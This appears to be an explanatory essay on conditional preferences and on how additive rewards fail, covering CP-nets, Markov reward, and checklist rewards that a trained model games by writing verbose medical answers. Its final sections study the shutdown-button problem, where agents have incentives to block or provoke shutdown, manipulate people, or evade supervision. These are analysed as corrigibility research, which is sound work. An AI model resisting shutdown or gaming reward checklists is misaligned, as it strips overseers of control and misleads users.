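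They also argue that it matters which duties someone has stated explicitly. "No dog" and "if there is a dog, it must be a poodle" are as consistent as the rules about gentle murder. If we add "no poodle", they think the rules contradict each other, although a ban on dogs already implies a ban on poodles. A ranking of outcomes can't represent the difference, because every ranking that fits the first two rules also fits the third. They therefore suggest ranking imperfect outcomes by how well each meets the explicitly stated duties, giving priority to duties that apply in better circumstances. Another explanation is that a speaker who bans poodles separately is hinting that she particularly dislikes them, and that dislike would be part of her ranking.

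A contrary-to-duty rule also differs from an exception. Suppose cottages must not have fences, except by the sea, and any fence must be white. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong. An inland owner with a white fence has obeyed the rule about colour but still owes the fine for having a fence.

The philosopher John Horty used an example about table manners to show that the Hansson-Lewis rule handles exceptions badly. Suppose you ought not to eat with your fingers unless the dish is asparagus, in which case you ought to. Under the rule, you don't eat with your fingers in the best outcomes overall, but you do in the best outcomes with asparagus. The best outcomes overall therefore contain no asparagus, so the rule implies that you ought not to have any.

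In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026), Parent proposed a solution that orders outcomes both by how ideal they are and by how normal they are. One outcome is at least as ideal as another if it breaks no rule that the other keeps. A general rule doesn't count as broken where a more specific rule overrides it. To make the example work, we also have to state that the dish isn't normally asparagus.

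| | Cutlery | Fingers |
|---|---|---|
| **Another dish (normal)** | Breaks no rule | Breaks "no fingers" |
| **Asparagus (unusual)** | Breaks "fingers for asparagus" | Breaks no rule |

To decide whether X ought to be the case given Y, Parent compares the most normal outcomes with Y and X to the most normal outcomes with Y but not X. X ought to be the case if the first group contains an outcome that nothing in the second equals or beats. You ought not to eat with your fingers, because on a normal evening using cutlery breaks no rule and using your fingers breaks one. If you are eating asparagus, using your fingers is better than using cutlery. But you have no duty to avoid asparagus, because eating it with your fingers breaks no rule and so is at least as ideal as any way of eating another dish. Without the ordering for normality, there would be no ban on fingers either, since eating asparagus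 with your fingers is as ideal as eating soup with a spoon.

Parent doesn't let the rule about gentle murder override the ban on murder, because you can't obey the ban while murdering someone. One rule overrides another only if its condition is more specific, the two rules require incompatible things, and the general rule can still be obeyed when the specific rule's condition holds. A rule to eat asparagus with your fingers can override a general rule to use cutlery, because you could still eat asparagus with cutlery.

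By this test, "a sign if there is a dog" is an exception to "no sign". So Parent's system makes Prakken and Sergot's rules consistent by allowing an exception, which Prakken and Sergot had ruled out. For the original dog rules, the system still doesn't rank a sign alone against a dog with a sign. The first breaks "no sign without a dog" and the second breaks "no dog", so neither is at least as ideal as the other.

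The siren example could easily mislead someone who relied on the Hansson-Lewis rule. Under that rule, "there should be no siren" and "if there is a fire, there should be a siren" together imply that there should be no fire. The conclusion is right, but the same reasoning would also imply that there should be no asparagus. The argument relies only on fires being an exception to the ban on sirens, whereas fires are bad because they burn houses down.

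### All else equal

In the CP-nets of Boutilier and colleagues, mentioned at the start for the diner's fish and wine, a statement of preference has a stronger meaning. "No dog" means that having no dog is better whether or not there is a sign, so long as the sign stays the same. On the Hansson-Lewis rule it concerns only the best outcomes. (The letters stand for "conditional preference".)

A CP-net has a point for each attribute, and an arrow from one attribute to another if the preference about the second depends on the first. Each attribute comes with a table that gives the preferred value for every combination of the attributes that point to it. For the woman with the siren, a single arrow runs from fire to siren, and the tables contain three statements:

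- No fire is better than a fire.
- If there is no fire, silence is better than the siren.
- If there is a fire, the siren is better than silence.

Each statement about the siren gives one comparison. She prefers the quiet night to the false alarm, and the fire with a siren to the silent fire. The statement about fire gives two, because it holds whether or not the siren sounds. She prefers the quiet night to the silent fire, and the false alarm to the fire with a siren. This last comparison links the two siren comparisons, so the three statements fix her whole ranking, from best to worst: the quiet night, the false alarm, the fire with a siren, the silent fire.

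The cottage rules, read in the same way, also allow only one ranking, in which the sign alone comes second. "All else equal" supplies the comparison between a sign alone and a dog with a sign, which the Hansson-Lewis rule left out. The CP-net's reading may still be wrong, because someone who says "no dog" may never have thought about a sign with no dog behind it. But if she would agree when asked that she prefers no dog whether or not there is a sign, the listener no longer has to guess how she would make that comparison.

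The method needs attributes that can vary independently. A murder can be gentle or violent, but "gentle with no murder" isn't an outcome, so a CP-net with separate attributes for murder and gentleness would include a meaningless combination. The Hansson-Lewis rule avoids this problem because it needs only a ranked set of outcomes.

The technician who wants the siren to match the fire prefers the siren if there is a fire and silence if there isn't. She also prefers a fire if the siren is sounding and no fire if it is silent. The arrows run both ways, so the net contains a cycle. Her four statements imply that the quiet night and the fire with a siren each rank above both the false alarm and the silent fire. They don't imply how to order the two matching outcomes or the two mismatches, so four rankings fit.

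The technician can also get stuck if she improves one attribute at a time. Suppose she would most like a fire with a siren, but is starting from a quiet night with neither. Lighting the fire without the siren makes things worse, and so does sounding the siren without a fire. She has to change both at once, and an assistant would find no reason to try that in her four statements.

A cyclic net can also be inconsistent. Someone might want the siren only if there is a fire, and want a fire only if the siren is silent. They then prefer the quiet night to the false alarm, the false alarm to the fire with a siren, the fire with a siren to the silent fire, and the silent fire to the quiet night. No ranking fits all four preferences, even though each makes sense separately. Nets without a cycle are always consistent and have exactly one best outcome. We can find it by following the arrows, choosing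 the preferred value of each attribute once we have settled everything that points to it.

Even a net without cycles may leave some outcomes unranked, such as the false alarm and the silent fire for someone who never wants a fire or a siren. No CP-net can determine whether the woman should switch on her siren when the probability of a fire is 0.3, because that depends on the sizes of the gain and the loss, and the net records only their signs.

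### How many numbers a utility function needs

We need a utility function to record how strong a preference is as well as its direction. For ten yes-or-no attributes, the number of values we have to find out depends heavily on the interactions we allow.

| Utility function | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| **Unrestricted** | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| **Interactions between pairs only** | 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 |
| **Additive** | 1 + 10 = 11 |

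The additive function starts from the utility of the outcome in which none of the ten events happens, and adds one number for each event that happens. (Scoring every value of every attribute separately, as before, takes 20 numbers, but nine are redundant.) Weighted checklists, which some developers use to train language models, are additive. The function in the middle row also has an interaction term for each of the 45 pairs. With only a fire and a siren, it is 10 - 2a - 10b + 5ab.

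For comparison, a CP-net without cycles, in which each attribute depends on at most one other, needs at most 19 statements. At least one attribute depends on no other and needs one statement, and the other nine need at most two each.

Fifty-six numbers can represent any flip in which one attribute depends on another, but they can't represent the preference of a man who wants a red shirt if his jacket and trousers match and a white one if they differ. Let r be the change in utility from switching a white shirt to red when the jacket and trousers are both white. With only pairwise interactions, a black jacket adds some number j to this change, and black trousers add some number t. He wants red when both are white and when both are black, so r and r + j + t must be positive, and so must their sum, 2r + j + t. He wants white when only one is black, so r + j and r + t must be negative, which would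 make their sum, also 2r + j + t, negative. The same sum can't be both positive and negative, so representing his preference requires a term for all three garments together.

*Generalized additive independence* allows such terms only where someone needs them. Engel and Wellman (2010), in *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, define it for groups of attributes that together include every attribute and may overlap. The condition holds if utility is a sum of functions, one for each group:

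u(a₁, ..., aₙ) = f₁(I₁) + f₂(I₂) + ... + f_g(I_g),

where I₁ to I_g are the groups. The function for the fire, the siren and the sprinkler had this form, with the fire in both groups. If every group contains a single attribute, utility is additive. If one group contains them all, there is no restriction. Ten attributes in a row, each interacting only with its neighbours, need 1 + 10 + 9 = 20 numbers. The jacket, trousers and shirt can form a group with eight values of its own, while the man's hat and shoes remain separate.

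Peter Fishburn derived this form of utility in 1967, and Bacchus and Grove named it. In the usual definition, the agent's preferences between lotteries depend only on the probabilities within each group. Engel and Wellman instead measure utility in money, so the difference in utility between two cars is the extra amount a buyer would pay for the better one. An interaction is then the extra amount she would pay for one feature because she is also getting another.

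Engel and Wellman's main application is to auctions in which a company buys something like hard drives from competing suppliers. A buyer may care more about speed if the drive is large, since more data will be moving, and less about a warranty if the drive is very reliable. Many earlier auctions allowed only additive preferences. Engel and Wellman designed an auction with prices for groups of attributes and simulated it with randomly generated preferences for buyers and suppliers. They compared it with an auction that used additive approximations of the same preferences. Under most conditions, theirs achieved a significantly higher surplus, which is the value of the drive to the buyer minus its cost to the supplier. The simulated traders had interacting preferences by design, so the result shows how much surplus can be lost by ignoring interactions, but not how common interactions are among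 real buyers.

The saving depends on choosing the right groups. If we put the fire and the siren in separate groups and nothing else connects them, asking more questions about either one will never reveal the flip.

### One question at a time

In referendums, people usually vote on each issue separately. Suppose a city votes on whether to build a stadium and, on the same ballot, whether to pay a team to move there. Three voters rank the possible outcomes as follows.

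| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mia** | Both | Team only | Neither | Stadium only |
| **Noor** | Neither | Team only | Both | Stadium only |
| **Owen** | Stadium only | Both | Neither | Team only |

Mia's ranking has the same structure as the siren ranking. She always wants the team, and wants the stadium only if the team comes. Noor never wants the stadium, but if the city builds it anyway, she would rather it had a team. Owen wants a stadium for concerts and has no interest in sport.

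If they all vote for their favourite combination, Mia and Owen approve the stadium by two votes to one, and Noor and Owen reject the team by the same margin. The city gets a stadium without a team, the worst result for both Mia and Noor. If Mia had voted against the stadium, the city would have had neither, which she prefers. But if Noor had supported the team, a vote against the stadium would have lost Mia her favourite result. Whether Mia wants a stadium depends on whether there will be a team, but the ballot has a separate question for each.

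Voting on the team first and the stadium second would keep the city from ending up with an empty stadium. If the team loses, Mia and Noor will both vote against the stadium, and if it wins, Mia and Owen will both vote for it. The first vote is then a choice between having both and having neither, so Owen should support the team even though he never wants a team for its own sake. If he votes against it out of habit, he won't get a stadium either.

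The city could also list all four combinations on a single ballot and let people rank them, so nobody would have to guess how the other vote will go. That is manageable for two proposals, but with ten the ballot would have 1,024 lines. With that many, the city would do better to find out which proposals depend on each other, group those, and ask about the rest separately.

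## What is lost when an agent's objective is a sum of scores

People who train artificial agents usually score each matter separately and add up the scores, as the city did with its ballot. A sum needs far fewer numbers than an unrestricted utility function, and anyone can see from the list of scores how much each event counts.

A sum is also easier to learn from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If we assume that each purchase adds its own amount to her utility, she probably likes apples more. If her utility can be any function of the whole sequence, her purchases fit equally well with a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think utility functions leave out much of what people value, but they agree that compact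 ones are useful in practice.

A flip rules out additive utility, so a designer needs to know which things the objective scores separately. These are moments in time in reinforcement learning, and checklist items in a newer method for training language models.

### Rewards that add up over time

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high total reward. At each step it is in some *state*, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. The reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The score for a run is the sum of its rewards, often with a *discount* that makes later ones count for less. Many researchers accept the *reward hypothesis* that anything we mean by a goal can be captured as maximising an expected sum of rewards.

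A Markov reward can represent the siren's flip because the fire is part of the current state. A machine that controls the siren could get +3 for sounding it during a fire and -2 for sounding it at any other time. A flip is harder to represent when the background condition is something the agent does at another step.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with two states and two actions. The agent should take a different action in each state, and either assignment is acceptable. The paper compares the task to "exclusive or", the logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of two statements is true. Weirich's gloves fit this pattern. Suppose a robot stops at two shelves and takes either a left or a right glove from each. We want a pair, and we don't care which glove comes from which shelf.

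Let L1 and R1 be the rewards for taking a left or a right glove from the first shelf, and L2 and R2 the rewards at the second. The two ways of getting a pair have totals of

L1 + R2 and R1 + L2,

and the two ways of failing have totals of

L1 + L2 and R1 + R2.

The totals for the two pairs add up to L1 + R1 + L2 + R2, and so do the totals for the two failures. The pairs therefore can't both score higher than both failures. If we make the two pairs tie for the best score, the failures must tie with them, and the robot has no reason to avoid bringing two left gloves.

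This proof assumes that the robot's actions don't change which states it visits. The robot stops once at each shelf whatever it takes, so each reward counts once. If it made several rounds, or if later rewards counted for less, each shelf's rewards would be multiplied by a weight, but the weights would be the same for all four policies, so the totals would still cancel. If taking a left glove sent the robot back to the first shelf, the weights would depend on the policy and the totals might not cancel.

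Abel and colleagues show that the task is impossible even then, whatever effect the actions have on later states and whatever the discount. A result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) helps explain why. A Markov reward determines a set of best actions for each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it always picks from these sets. So if left and right are both among the best actions at both shelves, a policy that takes two left gloves is as good as one that takes a pair.

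The same result rules out a reward for "always go in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Going north everywhere and going east everywhere would both be optimal, so going north in some places and east in others would be too. Also, no Markov reward can make it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

Abel and colleagues also consider a task in which every policy is acceptable except taking the second action in both states. For the robot, suppose any result is acceptable except two left gloves. No Markov reward can give all three acceptable results the same score and two left gloves a lower one. But if the acceptable results may have different scores, we can give 1 for each right glove and 0 for each left one. Two right gloves then score 2, a pair scores 1 and two left gloves score 0. As with health and wealth, a suitable choice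 of numbers removes the interaction because no preference has to flip. If only a pair is acceptable, a preference does have to flip, and no choice of numbers can remove the interaction.

To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. The proportion that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose tasks at random, so we can't tell from this how often the problem comes up in practice. Designers can check for it with the paper's efficient algorithm, which finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none, but they have to know the agent's environment. A task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward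 that works in all of them.

### Giving the agent a memory

The glove task becomes easy if the robot remembers what it took first. The state "at the second shelf" splits into two, one where the robot is holding a left glove and one where it is holding a right glove. We can then give a reward of 1 for completing a pair and 0 otherwise. The reward is still Markov and the total is still a sum, but the state now includes the background condition, just as it included the fire in the siren example.

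A robot that treated every possible history as a separate state would have to learn what to do in each one, and ten yes-or-no choices are enough to produce 1,024 histories. Abel and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that agents can learn well from rewards that depend on the whole history. Usually a small part of the history is enough, such as which glove the robot is holding, but someone has to work out in advance which part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention keeping a promise as something that rewards can't easily express unless designers choose the states carefully, because whether an agent should turn down a request today may depend on what it agreed to on Monday. They suggest temporal logic, a language for stating conditions on sequences of events, and *reward machines*, which keep a short record of what has happened and use it to determine the reward.

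We could also give the robot more than one total instead of a memory. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) examines the exclusive-or task using rewards with several dimensions. For the gloves, we could count left gloves in one total and right gloves in another, and accept a policy only if both totals are at least 1. Each total is a sum, but the rule that combines them isn't, since an extra right glove can't make up for a missing left one.

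### Checklists that add up

Reinforcement learning has improved language models most in areas like mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. No such software exists for medical advice. Developers therefore give a second language model, called the judge, a checklist or *rubric* to apply to each answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn the judge's verdicts into a reward with the formula

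reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + w_k),

where each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the criterion's weight. A language model writes between 7 and 20 criteria for every prompt. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake has a weight of 0.9. Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to make sense in isolation, so that the judge can assess it without the others.

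With these weights, an answer that misses an essential criterion can make up the loss exactly by meeting one important and one optional criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got the best overall results when they instead showed the judge the whole checklist and asked for a single score from 1 to 10. They describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies what a model learns from such a sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, to give medical advice. They then had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the judge during training, score its answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with a checklist for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria from physicians, not used in training, such as whether the answer makes an emergency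 referral clear.

Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model answered with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text. The researchers also had two language models compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a checklist. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66 percent of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 percent.

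The researchers saw the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescoring them. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points a harmless paraphrase added. A model that often gets the main decision wrong can therefore gain more reward by mentioning many small things than by improving the decision.

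### Criteria that must hold together

The researchers next put related criteria into groups, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Suppose a checklist for the feverish baby gives one point if the answer tells the parent to get urgent help above a certain temperature, and one point if it gives the right temperature. When the points are summed, an answer gets 1 for meeting only one criterion and 2 for meeting both. When the criteria are grouped, it gets 2 for meeting both and 0 otherwise, so the interaction term for the grouped score is 2 + 0 - 0 - 0 = 2.

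This interaction doesn't produce a flip, because meeting a criterion never lowers the reward, but it does change what is worth learning. Suppose the model gives the right temperature 20 percent of the time, whether or not it mentions urgent help. Going from never mentioning urgent help to always mentioning it adds 1 to the expected sum but only 0.4 to the expected reward for the group. If the model already mentions urgent help every time, learning to always give the right temperature adds 0.8 to the expected sum and 1.6 to the expected reward for the group.

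In the full method, a language model also rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. The description includes a *failure clause*, which names something that makes an answer lose all credit for the group, such as delaying urgent care. The table gives the results for several rewards.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **None (untrained model)** | 54.1 | 26.6 |
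| **Weighted sum** | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| **Weighted sum with one added criterion** | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| **Same criteria in groups** | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| **Same criteria, one overall score** | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| **Full method, one group** | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| **Full method, two to five groups** | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the model had lost, or about a third. The criteria, the prompts and the training procedure were the same, so this is good evidence that adding up the verdicts caused part of the loss. Shortening the answers by 42 percent recovered almost nothing, and so did tripling the weights of the critical criteria, which still leaves the reward a sum. The pattern was similar in a model twice the size, where appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 with the sum and to 45.8 with the full method.

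But the sum can't be the whole explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to the full method, which still adds up scores across groups, so extra material can still earn points. Yet the version with one group has nothing to add up, and it does no better on appropriateness and gives answers about three times as long as the untrained model's. Something else must be encouraging long answers that suit the user badly, perhaps the choice of criteria or the way the judge applies them.

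The added criterion in the table also suggests that the checklist was incomplete. It required an answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Scored separately and added to the rest, it recovered nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it nearly duplicates the physicians' criteria. That is a fair reason to exclude it, but the result still means that adding up scores from a better checklist can do much of what grouping does. Mahmoud and colleagues had already reported in 2026 that judges with a checklist can prefer a trained model when judges without one prefer the original, and they blamed checklists that leave out important kinds of failure. Incomplete checklists and the adding of scores could both be part of the problem.

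It isn't clear which alternative to the sum is best. Giving the original checklist one overall score, without grouping or rewriting, did as well as the full method. When GPT-5.6-luna scored the answers instead, plain grouping got 22.4, the overall score 21.6 and the full method 20.3, compared with 14.4 for the sum and 33.7 for the untrained model. Both judges scored every alternative above the sum and below the untrained model. When they compared answers without a checklist, they disagreed about whether the full method improved on the untrained model.

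No physicians rated the trained models' answers. On an existing set of physicians' ratings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), although it did worse on complex answers. On a common set of criteria for four subjects, training on a sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

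### Gates and other alternatives

Several other groups looked for alternatives to the plain sum in 2026. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide the criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is the usual weighted sum. Under this rule, an answer scored on Gunjal and colleagues' checklist could not make up for failing an essential criterion by meeting an important and an optional one.

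Yu and colleagues tested their method on questions about images. Depending on the training data, models trained with it scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks than models trained on the final answer alone. But the researchers also changed how the judge checks the criteria and how the scores are scaled, so we can't tell from these gains how much the gate contributed.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes work by Lv and colleagues, who record which criteria presuppose others. An answer that misses an earlier step then can't get full credit for a later one. Someone has to mark the connections between criteria, whereas a gate needs only a label for each criterion.

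Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat a checklist like an exam with easy and hard questions. Their reward is an estimate of the overall quality that best explains which criteria an answer met, so two answers with the same number of points can get different rewards. With another four-billion-parameter model, this reward beat the weighted sum by an average of 1.7 percentage points of criteria met over four datasets, with one training run for each method. The percentage of criteria met is closer to a measure of coverage than of appropriateness. Coverage also rose when appropriateness collapsed, so this gain can't show whether the answers suited their readers better.

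Equal weights don't even guarantee that criteria count equally. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that a judge's scores may differ greatly between answers that meet one criterion and answers that don't, but only slightly for another criterion. Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same effect also magnifies the judge's errors on criteria where its scores barely differ. In one test, rescaling lowered the proportion of sets of answers that the reward ranked entirely correctly from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. Fan and colleagues instead limit extreme scores before adding them up. They define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer actually meets, so they assume that meeting one criterion can make up for failing another, and their tests can't show whether it should.

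### Conditions in the question and conditions in the answer

None of these experiments tests a criterion that should count for an answer in one case and against it in another. One such criterion is whether the answer advises calling an ambulance. Someone with a mild headache after a day at a screen shouldn't get that advice, but someone with the sudden, worst headache of their life should. Whoever writes the checklists can see both prompts, so they can subtract a point for the advice on the first checklist and add one on the second, and each checklist is still a sum. Similarly, the woman with the siren could have one list of scores for nights with a fire and another for nights without.

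Separate checklists work here because the prompt settles the background condition before the model writes anything. They don't help if the condition is part of the answer. Suppose someone asks for a formal letter to a bank manager. By British convention, a letter that greets her by name ends "Yours sincerely", and one that begins "Dear Sir or Madam" ends "Yours faithfully". If either style will do, there are two correct letters and two incorrect ones, as with the robot and the gloves. If one criterion scores the greeting and another scores the ending, the two correct letters have the same combined score as the two incorrect ones, so no weights can put both correct letters above both incorrect ones.

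Giving credit only when a letter both greets her by name and ends "Yours sincerely" doesn't solve the problem either, because the other correct letter then scores nothing, the same as an incorrect one. Yazdani and colleagues' reward can't solve it with these two criteria, because meeting one more criterion always raises the reward. "Yours sincerely" would earn something under either greeting.

A sum can work if we change the criteria. We could replace the two criteria with one, "the ending matches the greeting", much as we redescribed the siren by whether it matched the fire. Two groups of criteria, one for each correct letter, would also work if the checklist included both greetings and both endings. A judge who reads the whole letter might notice a mismatch without either change. But anyone who writes criteria for the judge to check one at a time has to realise that the greeting and the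 ending depend on each other. The model chooses the greeting, so it controls the background condition. This is harmless only because the person asking doesn't mind which correct letter they get.

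## When the agent can influence the condition: the shutdown button

An agent's control over the background condition matters much more when the condition is an order to stop. Suppose an artificial agent has a shutdown button. Its developers want it to keep working unless someone presses the button, and to shut down if someone does. They also want it to leave the button alone, because the decision to shut it down should be theirs. They might give it these utilities.

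| | Continues | Shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| **Not pressed** | 10 | 0 |
| **Pressed** | 4 | 6 |

Shutting down lowers the agent's utility by 10 if nobody has pressed the button and raises it by 2 if somebody has. An additive utility function can't express this preference, because shutting down would have the same effect in both cases. To express it, a function needs a separate value for each of the four combinations of button state and action, which gives an interaction term of 2 - (-10) = 12.

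But those numbers also make the agent prefer that nobody press the button, which the developers didn't ask for. The agent does whatever is best in each row, so it gets 10 if nobody presses the button and 6 if somebody does. It would therefore give up as much as 4 units of utility to prevent a press. If locking a door cut the chance of a press from 50 to 10 percent, the lock would be worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 units to the agent. The agent shuts down willingly once someone presses the button, but until then it has a reason to keep people away from it.

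If we replace the 6 with 13, both conditional preferences stay the same, but the agent now gains 3 from a press. It would try to cause one by pressing the button itself or by alarming someone who can reach it. With 10 in place of 6, the agent is indifferent, so any small side benefit can lead it to cause or prevent a press. For example, it will unplug the button if that makes a desk slightly easier to clean.

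All three agents satisfy the developers' two conditional preferences. Leaving ties aside, these preferences allow the same six rankings as in the siren example, with the press in place of the fire and shutting down in place of the siren. Three of the rankings place continuing without a press highest, and the other three place shutting down after a press highest. Every strict ranking therefore gives the agent a reason to prevent the press or to cause it. Only a tie between these two outcomes avoids this. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls such a tie a knife edge, because making either outcome slightly better or worse breaks it.

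In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it. They looked for a utility function that would make an agent shut down safely when someone pressed a shutdown button, without giving it an incentive to prevent or cause the press. They also wanted any systems the agent built to behave the same way. None of the proposals they examined clearly met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open" in the abstract.

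One response is to accept an agent that wants to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* that such an agent will push its own off-button if it can reach it. An agent that works out how to escape human control would then shut down instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent like this would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson consider this objection less serious than it sounds, but it is a real worry for an agent that can't reach its own button, since behaving dangerously might be the quickest way to get someone to press it.

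### Compensating the agent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

In the table, we can do this by adding 4 to both outcomes in which someone presses the button. Continuing after a press is then worth 8 and shutting down is worth 10. The agent still prefers to shut down after a press, and a press no longer leaves it worse off. But the developers can't fix the 4 in advance, because an agent about to finish a valuable job has more to lose than one that has just started. The amount added has to follow the agent's changing estimate of what it would lose.

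The compensation also has to cover the right loss. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a naive version in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent would expect once it had reached the state with the button. In the table, that could mean matching the 4 it would get by continuing after a press. The agent would still lose 6 whenever someone pressed the button, so it would try to avoid that situation. A better version gives the agent the 10 it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown.

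Even a perfectly compensated agent pursues its normal objective as if a shutdown instruction could never come, as Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) explains. It therefore has no reason to repair a broken button, or to leave its work in a safe state in case someone stops it. A robot with an even chance of being switched off halfway up a ladder would plan its climb as if the chance were zero. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch as one aim of this research, but indifference alone doesn't achieve it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds that indifference doesn't make the agent honest or ensure that the agents it builds will accept shutdown.

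Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) develops a scheme that meets six requirements for corrigibility, but only if the agent's original goal gives it no incentive to manipulate the button and the designers take some physical measures to protect the button. These conditions are reasonable, but they mean that the utility function alone isn't enough to make the agent corrigible.

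### Uncertainty about what the human wants

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different approach, the *off-switch game*. The robot's only objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can carry out a plan immediately, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or -6 to the human, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 2. If the robot defers to a human who always chooses correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is worth 10, so deferring has an expected value of 5. The robot has no reason to disable the switch, because the human uses it only when the plan would do harm. It also has no reason to switch itself off before the human decides. Whether it prefers to shut down still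 depends on the human's decision, but only because that decision is evidence about the plan.

If the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, deferring is worth 4.2, still more than acting immediately. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 2, deferring to the same human is worth only 1.8, so the robot should act without asking. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove more generally that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences will evade the supervision of a human who sometimes makes mistakes. An uncertain robot may or may not defer. A robot's reason to defer to someone will therefore tend to weaken as it learns more about what she wants.

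Benavoli and colleagues also point out that developers can make people look less rational than they are. When developers collect preferences to train a language model, they usually make people choose between two answers, even when a person can't compare them. That person may then choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. A robot that treats this inconsistency as a mistake will have less reason to defer to them.

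*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) raises the more basic objection that the off-switch game assumes the robot is already trying to maximise a human's utility. Getting a robot to do that is a hard unsolved problem, and a shutdown button is most useful when developers have failed at it. The result can also fail when the robot and the human observe different things. Nayebi reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait for her, because waiting conveys information.

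### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Thornley gives up the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. He calls a possible life of the agent a *trajectory*, and two trajectories have the same length if the agent shuts down after the same number of steps in both. He proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making five paperclips to four in a ten-step life, but have no preference between a ten-step life and a twenty-step life, however many paperclips it makes in each.

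Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. He compares this with someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always takes the mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. No utility function can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, which need different numbers. The choices don't seem strange, though, and they show how a lack of preference can survive an improvement to one option. A large enough change to the ice cream would create a preference, but no change would do so for Thornley's agent, so its lack of preference doesn't depend on an exact balance between the options.

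It also removes both of the original table's preferences between shutting down and continuing. These options lead to lives of different lengths, so the agent has no preference between them, whether or not someone has pressed the button. Pressing the button therefore doesn't flip its preference. The agent accepts shutdown because it is unwilling to give up anything to change how long it lasts.

Thornley argues that a competent agent assigns some probability to every possible length of its life, whatever it does. He then considers an agent that cares only about paperclips and can allow or resist shutdown. It loses one paperclip if it resists.

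| | If it has one working step | If it has two working steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Allows shutdown** | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| **Resists shutdown** | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |

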